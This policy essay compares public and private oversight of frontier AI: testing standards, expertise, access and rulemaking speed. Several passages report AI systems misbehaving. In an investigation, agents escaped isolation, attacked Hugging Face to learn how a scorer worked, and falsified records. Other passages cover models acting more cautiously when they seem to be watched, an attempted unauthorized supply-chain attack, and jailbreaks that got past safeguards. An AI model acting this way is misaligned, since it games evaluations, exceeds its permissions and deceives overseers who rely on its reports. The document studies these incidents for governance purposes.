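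Congress could fix much of this with a small change. It could require the Secretary to accept or reject each warning in writing within a few days, with a copy to the congressional committees that oversee the department, and pause the release until the Secretary answered. This would leave the decision with the Secretary but prevent the Secretary from ignoring a warning. Because the pause would give auditors some power over releases, it would need a short time limit and a penalty for false alarms. Otherwise an overcautious auditor could delay every model it examined.

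## Are there standards clear enough to apply?

A penalty for false alarms works only if people can tell a false alarm from a real one, and a referee has the same problem with every verdict. It needs a rulebook clear enough that two competent examiners, given the same model and evidence, would usually agree. Frontier AI has few such rules. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". But some kinds of standard are much easier to apply than others.

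### Limits, processes and safety cases

A measured limit is a level of dangerous capability that a model must not exceed, either at all or without extra safeguards. OpenAI's internal safety policy has one for hacking, called "Cyber Critical". To find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it, OpenAI tested the model on the Firefox browser and on Chromium, the software underlying Chrome. Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the limit, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

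An outside examiner could repeat those tests and see whether any attack worked. But someone must first judge which software the model should attack, which tools it should get and how long it should have. OpenAI claims only that Sol stayed below the limit "under the conditions tested", and it concedes that such limits cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

A required process is easier to check. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. An examiner could confirm from the company's systems that it keeps the data that long. Anthropic has also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks "quickly", but two examiners could easily disagree about whether it had, because the promise sets no deadline and doesn't define "significant".

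Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a particular day, because models change between tests. This seems right for now, as long as customers do not take the certificate as proof that the model is safe.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer makes a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defends the model with an argument of roughly this structure, although the company did not call it a safety case. The main claim was that Fable was about as risky as models already on the market. The smaller claims were that any jailbreak would be either narrow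 or very expensive to develop, and that monitoring would quickly catch the ones that worked. The evidence included thousands of hours of attacks by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

An examiner can verify that the testing took place and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Estimating how likely somebody is to find one next month is much harder, and Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. The examiner also has to decide whether "about as risky as existing models" is safe enough. Competent people could disagree on both points without either being mistaken. Safety cases suit new technology because the developer has to defend its assumptions, including ones that no standard test covers. But whoever accepts or rejects a safety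 case is deciding how much risk to allow, which is closer to a regulator's job than a referee's.

### Turning a rule about biological weapons into a pass mark

Suppose Congress passed a law saying that "the model must not give serious help with a biological weapon". Almost everyone would agree with it, but an examiner could not apply it until somebody had defined nearly every word.

| Words in the rule | What somebody has to decide | Why it matters |
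|---|---|---|
| "the model" | Whether to test it with its safeguards on or off | Safeguards limit an ordinary user, but a thief or someone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to remove them |
| "give" | How hard the testers should try | A model may refuse a direct request and give in after a thousand attempts |
| "serious" | How much help is too much, and compared with what | Search engines and older models already provide some help |
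| "help" | Whom the model is helping | A novice and a trained biologist need different things |
| "a biological weapon" | Which tasks should stand in for making one | Nobody can run the real test, so examiners need harmless substitutes |
| "must not" | How sure the examiner has to be, and who has the burden of proof | This settles the verdict when results are unclear |

An invented example shows how much depends on these decisions. An examiner recruits 200 people with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that requires some of the same skills. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model with its safeguards on. In the internet-only group, 10 out of 100 succeed, compared with 18 out of 100 in the group with the model.

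The model seems to have raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, but some of that could be luck. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.18 × 0.82/100), or about 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the results, therefore runs from about −2 to +18 points. Here are three reasonable pass marks:

- The model fails if the trial shows with 95% confidence that it helped. It passes, because the range includes zero.
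- The model passes only if the trial shows with 95% confidence that it helped by less than 10 points. It fails, because the range extends to 18.
- The model fails if people who use it succeed at least 1.5 times as often. It fails, because they succeeded 1.8 times as often.

The first two differ mainly in who has to prove what, and they lead to opposite verdicts on the same results. A bigger trial would help, but it might have to be very big. If the true improvement was 8 points, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each group before the top of the range fell below 10.

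The task also covers only part of the work of making a weapon. Suppose the work took five steps, each with these odds, and success at one step did not affect the next. The model would then raise a novice's chance of completing all five from 1 in 100,000 to about 19 in 100,000, a nineteenfold increase in a very small number. Whether that increase is "serious" depends on how many people might try, how many others they might kill, and how much useful biology the public would give up to prevent it.

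Better science could narrow the uncertainty, but someone would still have to choose between the three pass marks, and a certifier who made that choice would be writing the standard.

### How far can examiners trust the tests?

Even a precise pass mark depends on accurate measurements. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but if models respond to outside examiners the same way, they will look slightly safer in tests than they are in ordinary use.

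The problem is also becoming harder to spot. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, proposes sampling a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this cannot reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is especially strong for biological weapons, where examiners cannot wait for a real attempt.

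Results also depend on how an examiner runs the test. On ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws, all three GPT-5.6 models scored higher when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A developer could therefore stay under a limit by testing its model at a low reasoning setting.

Even a time limit can be ambiguous. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on an early-access service that responds faster than the public one, then converted the times to the public service's speed. Some attempts that finished within the two-hour or six-hour limit would have exceeded it at public speed, so an examiner using the public service might have cut them off and recorded a lower score. OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote, but a standard would have to specify which service's speed to use when measuring time.

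Benchmarks themselves can be faulty. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that they "saturate", meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them, and that results often come without a statement of uncertainty. Mistakes in the answer key can be worse, because in a test of dangerous knowledge they make a model look safer. If a model fails when it scores above 60%, one that knows the right answer to 65% of the questions should fail. But if the key is wrong on a tenth of those answers, the model will score only about 58.5% and pass, and its developer would have little reason to look for the error.

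### The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The US government made two decisions about frontier models in summer 2026 without a published standard. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

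On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent about the jailbreak. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, according to a source close to the company quoted in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The Commerce Department then barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

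The government cited national security, fearing that hostile users could bypass the safeguards and carry out cyberattacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that, according to administration officials, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

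Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It reported that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But even if its results are right, the government may also have had a point, because Amazon did get past a safeguard. Fable would fail a rule that nobody may bypass the safeguards, but it might pass a rule that a bypass must not give attackers more than they could get elsewhere. Choosing between these rules is the "compared with what" decision from the biological weapons example, and nobody had published an answer. Anthropic argued that the stricter rule would stop every new release, because no developer can yet block all jailbreaks.

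Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards whose failure had just led the government to force a model off the market.

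Before GPT-5.6 was released, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit it to customers the government had approved, about 20 companies at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Less than two weeks earlier, an official had suggested that only models more capable than Mythos would need to go through the government. Both descriptions came from unnamed people and may be imprecise, but developers had no published text to check them against. OpenAI's finding that Sol was below the company's own Cyber Critical limit did not settle whether to restrict the release, because the government was using Mythos for comparison.

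OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, after CAISI had done more testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied the government had approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". Kessler's testimony about a week later makes that denial hard to accept. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they did not follow the supposedly voluntary process.

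Dean Ball made the best-known criticism in *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in late June. He agreed that the security concerns were serious but argued that the government had created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials running it. He predicted that they would refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. He also thought that developers can learn how to make models safe only by watching large numbers of people use them, and that each week of delay cuts into the few months in which a new model earns back much of its cost. Ball works for OpenAI, though he says the essay does not represent its views.

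His prediction was wrong, since both models were back on general release within weeks and no standard had appeared. His main complaint holds up better, because a third developer could not have learned from these two cases what it had to do to avoid the same treatment. The Fable episode also partly supports his point about learning from use, because outsiders found the jailbreak within days of release and Anthropic then built a better filter. But a few days could have been too long if the jailbreak had been more dangerous.

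The White House finalized a testing framework in early August but disclosed neither the document nor the measurements it uses, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

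Some secrecy is reasonable. Trump's June order provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. Publishing the questions could help both attackers and developers who wanted to train their models to pass. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the pass mark. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of what a model can do.

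### An agency with discretion, or certifiers who experiment?

Some people conclude from the lack of good standards that an agency should have broad discretion, because a new danger may appear before anyone has written a rule about it. Others conclude the opposite. Kessler expects more rules on releases but told the committee that he does not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The summer's events show the weakness of relying on discretion alone. Commerce acted through a private letter that, according to Anthropic, did not say specifically what the danger was. Courts can develop a vague law into usable rules because judges publish their reasons and later judges follow them. If the agency also had to publish its reasons, with secret details removed, each decision would make the next one easier to predict.

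The other conclusion is that competing certifiers should try different tests until some prove better. This could work well for safeguards against jailbreaks. Hackers start attacking a new model as soon as it comes out, so a government could soon see which certifier had overestimated the model's defences. It would work much less well for biological weapons, because catastrophes are too rare to expose a lax certifier. But the government could test certifiers by giving each one a model with a planted weakness and seeing which of them found it.

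However, certifiers should not experiment with the pass mark. In the invented trial, one certifier could pass the model and another fail it on the same results, and a developer would hire the first. It would be better for a public body to make the decisions in the table and publish them, while certifiers competed to find better ways of measuring.

There is also a case for funding the experiments publicly. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) proposes a network of university and nonprofit laboratories with their own computing power, funded by government and philanthropy. The laboratories would publish their methods as well as their results, so other researchers could find a bad answer key or an unrealistic time limit. They could also check developers' claims, such as Anthropic's claims about what weaker models can do.

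The industry has started to write one of the missing standards itself. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it

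This would have given the two sides in June something more specific to argue about. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion. But the June outline gives no weights for combining the scores and no total at which a government should withdraw a model. The companies drafting it also sell the models that would be scored, so they should not choose that total.

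## Who has the expertise and the access?

Thomas, like Hadfield and Clark, expects private bodies to have more expertise than an agency, but the private bodies that know the most about frontier models are the developers. A private certifier or auditor starts outside the company, as an agency does. To apply even a clear standard, either one needs skilled staff, access to the developer's models and records, and enough computing power to run serious tests.

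### Can a government hire the experts?

CAISI's whole budget of $10 million would pay for ten good AI engineers, at the $1 million a year Thomas says each one costs, with nothing left over. Congress has given CAISI the same amount for three years in a row, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill from Representative Obernolte would double it, but he told a hearing in July that CAISI needed closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, said at the same hearing that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty".

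CAISI can already skip some of the usual federal hiring steps because of a "severe shortage of candidates", according to its job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. The notice also says that a recruit may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job would end unless someone certified in writing that keeping the recruit "advances the public interest". An engineer might reasonably prefer an offer from an AI company.

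CAISI had other problems in 2026 that more money would not have solved. In April the administration fired a new director within days. According to Ball in Hyperdimensional, the director had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ball knew of nobody else in the administration with frontier AI experience. Ball also cited reports that the remaining staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and could not talk to other agencies. The next director left in July. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

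Britain's AI Security Institute is a better test of whether a public body can hire experts. The institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, which is roughly eight times CAISI's. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other senior staff have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The institute attracts these people even though its highest offer is only about a fifth of Thomas's $1 million benchmark. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to UK AISI's recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*. Britain has kept its civil-service salaries but nearly doubles them for a few specialists. At the top level, a special technical allowance adds £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. The institute also offers early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, the chance to publish and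 direct contact with the prime minister's office.

UK AISI's account of its own talent is naturally flattering, but outsiders can judge some of its work. In October 2026, for example, it published an examination of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches its targets through software they rely on. An American agency might need to pay more than UK AISI does, because it would compete more directly with employers in San Francisco. But it probably would not need to pay $1 million, which weakens Thomas's claim that only a private body could afford the staff.

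The EU's AI Office has had a harder time. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had trouble recruiting, though its safety unit attracted some top researchers. In June 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40, most with technical backgrounds, worked in that unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that by August the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. A panel of 60 independent experts will also advise the Office.

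Private evaluators are not obviously better staffed. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their best people are very good. In METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for example, the reviewers publicly found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Among other things, they objected to a survey's small sample and overly coarse questions. But checking a general-purpose model can require experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and no small nonprofit is likely to employ them all.

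### Access by permission or by right

The four bodies differ even more in how they get to see a model.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $10 million a year | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit | Small nonprofit, with six staff placed inside Anthropic |
| How it gets access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary cooperation, often before release | Legal demands | Voluntary agreements |
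| If a developer refuses | No power of its own, though the Commerce Department can restrict exports | No power to insist | The Commission can fine the developer | No power to insist |

Only the AI Office can demand access, with fines for developers that refuse, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The news site Forkast reported that by September the Office had sent binding requests for information to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its reach is still incomplete, because developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

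Private evaluators have gained better access over time, but only with the companies' consent. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be called an audit, because it lacked the necessary access and had signed nondisclosure agreements. METR later reviewed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but any of them could have withdrawn partway through.

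This dependence can make evaluators cautious even when they take no money. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack shows how much a skilled private team can learn from a cooperative company. No agency ordered the investigation. METR had just called publicly for independent inquiries into such incidents, and it agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. It is unclear which of them first proposed the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates it would cover and asked METR to add one of the seven questions.

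Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the results. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another during the hacking test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified part of the record of what they did, though METR found only small tests of the technique.

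The investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions. They also had the messages from the agents' main message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. During the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger one. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE" was part of an important agent's name and not a stage of a project.

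To test the larger set, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This was a sensible check, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not have revealed anything missing from both.

METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had shut down and closed to its own researchers too. The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would probably ask:

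- how the behaviour arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had penetrated other systems
- whether OpenAI's planned fixes were good enough

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report apart from the broad terms of the engagement. For example, it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how the main model had been trained and used. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. It stood by its findings but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. A legal right to investigate would have removed most of that worry.

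METR charged no fee, but OpenAI covered the computing cost by giving it free credits for OpenAI's models. METR used about $400,000 worth in six days, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR found no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule it out.

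An examiner with its own computing budget could have used a different developer's model to check the work, provided OpenAI let it use the transcripts that way. Money matters for ordinary tests too. In July the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. But developers rarely let anyone else run their closed models, so even an examiner with its own computers needs the developer to provide the model and allow enough use of it.

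METR had said that a full investigation, which would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The six-day investigation was valuable, but it did not give the public an independent explanation of the causes.

### What embedded evaluators would add

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could watch a model being trained, talk to the people building it and ask about problems before they become public. That could fill some of the gaps in METR's investigation.

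The promises proved difficult to negotiate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports, but said it normally redacts confidential information.

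Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees received offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

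OpenAI was still finalizing its contracts in October. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell an embedded evaluator less. Private interviews with staff, which METR has asked developers to allow, would help.

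Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, while Anthropic could narrow METR's access or end the arrangement. The comparison therefore supports the government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act at least as well as it supports Anthropic's plan.

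### Security clearances and trade secrets

Some information will remain off limits to most evaluators, however good their access. Some tests require American security clearances, which Thomas notes are closed to foreign nationals, and this excludes part of an international workforce. The British institute can hire people of any nationality for some jobs after basic checks, and it requires higher clearances only for roles that need them.

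A private evaluator cannot avoid this problem, because the government issues its clearances. The process can be slow even for the government's own recruits. In September, the federal cybersecurity agency had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

Trade secrets are more of a problem for private evaluators than for public ones. Anthropic gives METR's team no routine access to its models' architecture, partly because METR also works with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Such rules protect secrets, but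 they make it harder to compare developers' safety practices. They also require more experts, who are scarce. Placing six evaluators at each of five developers would take thirty people.

Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR commissions or conducts security tests at least once a year and regularly reviews who can see what, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Yet a detail that would help a competitor may also explain why a model is dangerous. The training details that OpenAI cut from METR's report might have helped outsiders judge whether the same behaviour could recur. An agency with a duty of secrecy could see such details at every company and would have no commercial reason to share them with a rival. It could still be hacked, so it would need security at least as good as the companies'.

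### Does it matter whether the examiner is public or private?

Whether an institution is public or private explains little of the gap in expertise. CAISI and the British institute are both public, but Britain has given its institute far more money and steadier support, and pays specialists extra. METR has excellent staff, but what it learned about the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI giving it access. The AI Office has the strongest legal rights of the four but may not yet have enough people to use them fully.

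Congress could correct most of these weaknesses in either kind of body. It could let an agency pay technical allowances as Britain does, or give licensed auditors a legal right to enter, as the FRONTIER Act would. It could also combine both kinds of body. In 2025 CAISI's predecessor authorized a private company, Scale AI, to evaluate models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

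Even if a public agency paid its experts more, an administration could still dismiss them or stop them from publishing. Both happened at CAISI in 2026. A private evaluator is safer from the president, but developers can withdraw its access at any time. A legal right of access would fix that problem. To reduce political interference, Congress could require CAISI to publish its findings, with secrets removed, and protect its technical staff from dismissal over an unwelcome result.

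## How fast each can write and change rules

When an examiner discovers a new danger, somebody still has to turn the finding into a rule that developers must follow. Supporters of private oversight often argue that private bodies do this faster than agencies. That depends on whether speed means the time needed to set up the institution, revise a standard or decide a single case. For example, the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 within a day of hearing about the jailbreak, but the government still had no published standard for such decisions when the department lifted the controls 18 days later.

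### Setting up the institution

Congress made reliability standards for the electricity grid compulsory in 2005. Over about eighteen months, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) opened a new office, wrote the procedures, certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write the standards, and approved the first 83. That was quick, but NERC already existed and had voluntary standards to build on, while an AI body would start with much less.

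Licensing private certifiers takes time too. California has until 2028 to write its rules for approving them, and the draft SAFE AI Act would give a federal regulator 18 months before most of the act's measures applied. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to open their Standards Authority about half a year after Hassabis's essay. They could plan this because they weren't waiting for a law to make the authority's rules binding.

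### Revising a standard

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 agency rules and found that they took about four years on average, with a range of about one year to nearly 14. Sixteen older case studies can't establish an average for the whole government, and the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* warns against judging rulemaking by a few slow examples. But agencies still generally have to gather comments and information from the public and from experts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains, and GAO notes that a rule with large economic effects then has to wait 60 days before it applies.

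Agency officials told GAO that two older laws, one on paperwork and one on the burden of rules on small businesses, took more of their resources than newer White House requirements did. Congress could exempt an AI regulator from much of this work, since rules for a few very large companies hardly need a small-business analysis.

FINRA's rules must also pass a government review. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publishing a proposed rule to approve or reject it, according to FINRA. In January 2024 FINRA asked to cut the time brokers have to report certain bond trades from 15 minutes to one. The SEC published the proposal on 25 January, extended its review, opened formal proceedings in April and extended the review again. The SEC's *Notice of Designation of Longer Period for Commission Action on Proceedings* (2024) set the final deadline for 20 September, 239 days after publication.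 The SEC approved the change, but the next year FINRA proposed keeping the 15-minute limit, and the SEC took extra time to review that proposal too, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Takes Extra Nap on FINRA's Bond Reporting Tweak* (2025).

The SEC (2024) also gave itself the full 240 days for another FINRA rule that year. These two cases may be slower than most, but the 240 days do not include the time FINRA spends drafting a rule and getting its board's approval.

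One grid standard took about three and a half years to go from risk report to approval. In October 2022 a NERC report examined the risk of a coordinated cyberattack on many small, lightly protected facilities. On 20 December 2024 NERC submitted a standard to FERC that requires utilities to verify remote users, protect their login details and detect malicious traffic. FERC proposed to approve it nine months later and published its approval on 24 March 2026, effective 26 May, according to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

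The process took about three years and seven months from the report to the effective date. NERC took 26 months to produce the standard. FERC then spent 15 months reviewing it, although NERC and the industry's trade associations supported it as written and FERC changed nothing. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after NERC's report and GPT-5 seven months before FERC approved the standard.

NERC spends much of its time getting its members to agree. A draft needs at least two-thirds of a weighted vote, and the average project takes three ballots, each with a comment period of 30 to 45 days. A task force reviewing the process called this cycle "Lather, Rinse, Repeat" in NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025).

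NERC tried to speed up its rule-writing in 2023 but found no significant reduction in the total time. Its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding 2023 Revisions* (2025) reports savings of 45 of the 819 days spent on repeat comment periods and 10 of the 489 days spent on final ballots. Staff had recommended a shorter comment procedure for six proposed projects, but the committee in charge chose the longer one for five of them. Mitchell's *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (2026) describes a larger set of reforms that NERC accepted in February 2026, including a simpler balloting system and a twice-yearly review of priorities. These reforms were due to be phased in from May, so it is too early to judge them.

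Europe's technical standards for high-risk AI systems have taken even longer. Companies can use them to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025 the two organizations adopted emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026, but CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards were not expected until April 2027, almost four years after the request.

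Adam Leon Smith, an AI standards specialist, blames the delay on complex work, some new kinds of requirements and the need for agreement in a very large and varied committee. The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on high-risk systems, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, by contrast, came out in July 2025, a year after the Act was published. Because signing was voluntary, the drafters did not have to settle every disagreement first. But even a year is a long time in frontier AI development. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in the eleven months to July 2026.

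### Deciding a single case

Decisions about one model can be much faster. Hassabis's plan, for example, allows up to 30 days for testing. Disputes are slower. The SEC ordinarily aims to rule on a firm's appeal, including one against a FINRA decision, within eight months of receiving the last written arguments, or ten in a complex case, which is a long time in the life of a frontier model.

### A new hazard on day 0

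Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a university team finds that several released models can help with a dangerous laboratory technique that no existing test covers. Assume Congress has already set up all four institutions in the table and their staff start work that day.

| Institution | Step | Estimated date | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed certifier | Writes a new test | Day 30 (31 January 2027) | Assumption, since there is no record to go by |
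| | Uses it on every client | By day 395 (31 January 2028) | Yearly audits, as in Ball's plan |
| Supervised industry body | Consults its members on a draft | Day 105 (16 April 2027) | Three comment periods at NERC, at the shortest normal length |
| | Agency publishes the rule | Day 119 (30 April 2027) | The 14 days between filing and publication of FINRA's bond rule, from the SEC |
| | Agency approves the rule | By day 359 (26 December 2027) | The 240-day limit described by FINRA |
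| Agency using ordinary rulemaking | Issues the final rule | January 2028 at the quickest; January 2031 on average | The one-year minimum and four-year average from GAO |
| | Rule takes effect | March 2028 at the quickest; March 2031 on average | The 60-day wait described by GAO |
| Agency with emergency powers | Halts a model | Day 1 (2 January 2027) | The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 |
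| | Order lapses unless extended | Day 4 (5 January) or day 46 (16 February) | ARI's 72-hour limit, or the FRONTIER Act's 45 days |

The certifier could write a new test quickly, but the test would bind only its own clients, who could switch to a rival. It could also act that quickly only if the hazard falls under an outcome the government has already set, such as not helping with biological weapons. Otherwise, it would have to wait for the government to add one, which might take an ordinary agency rule.

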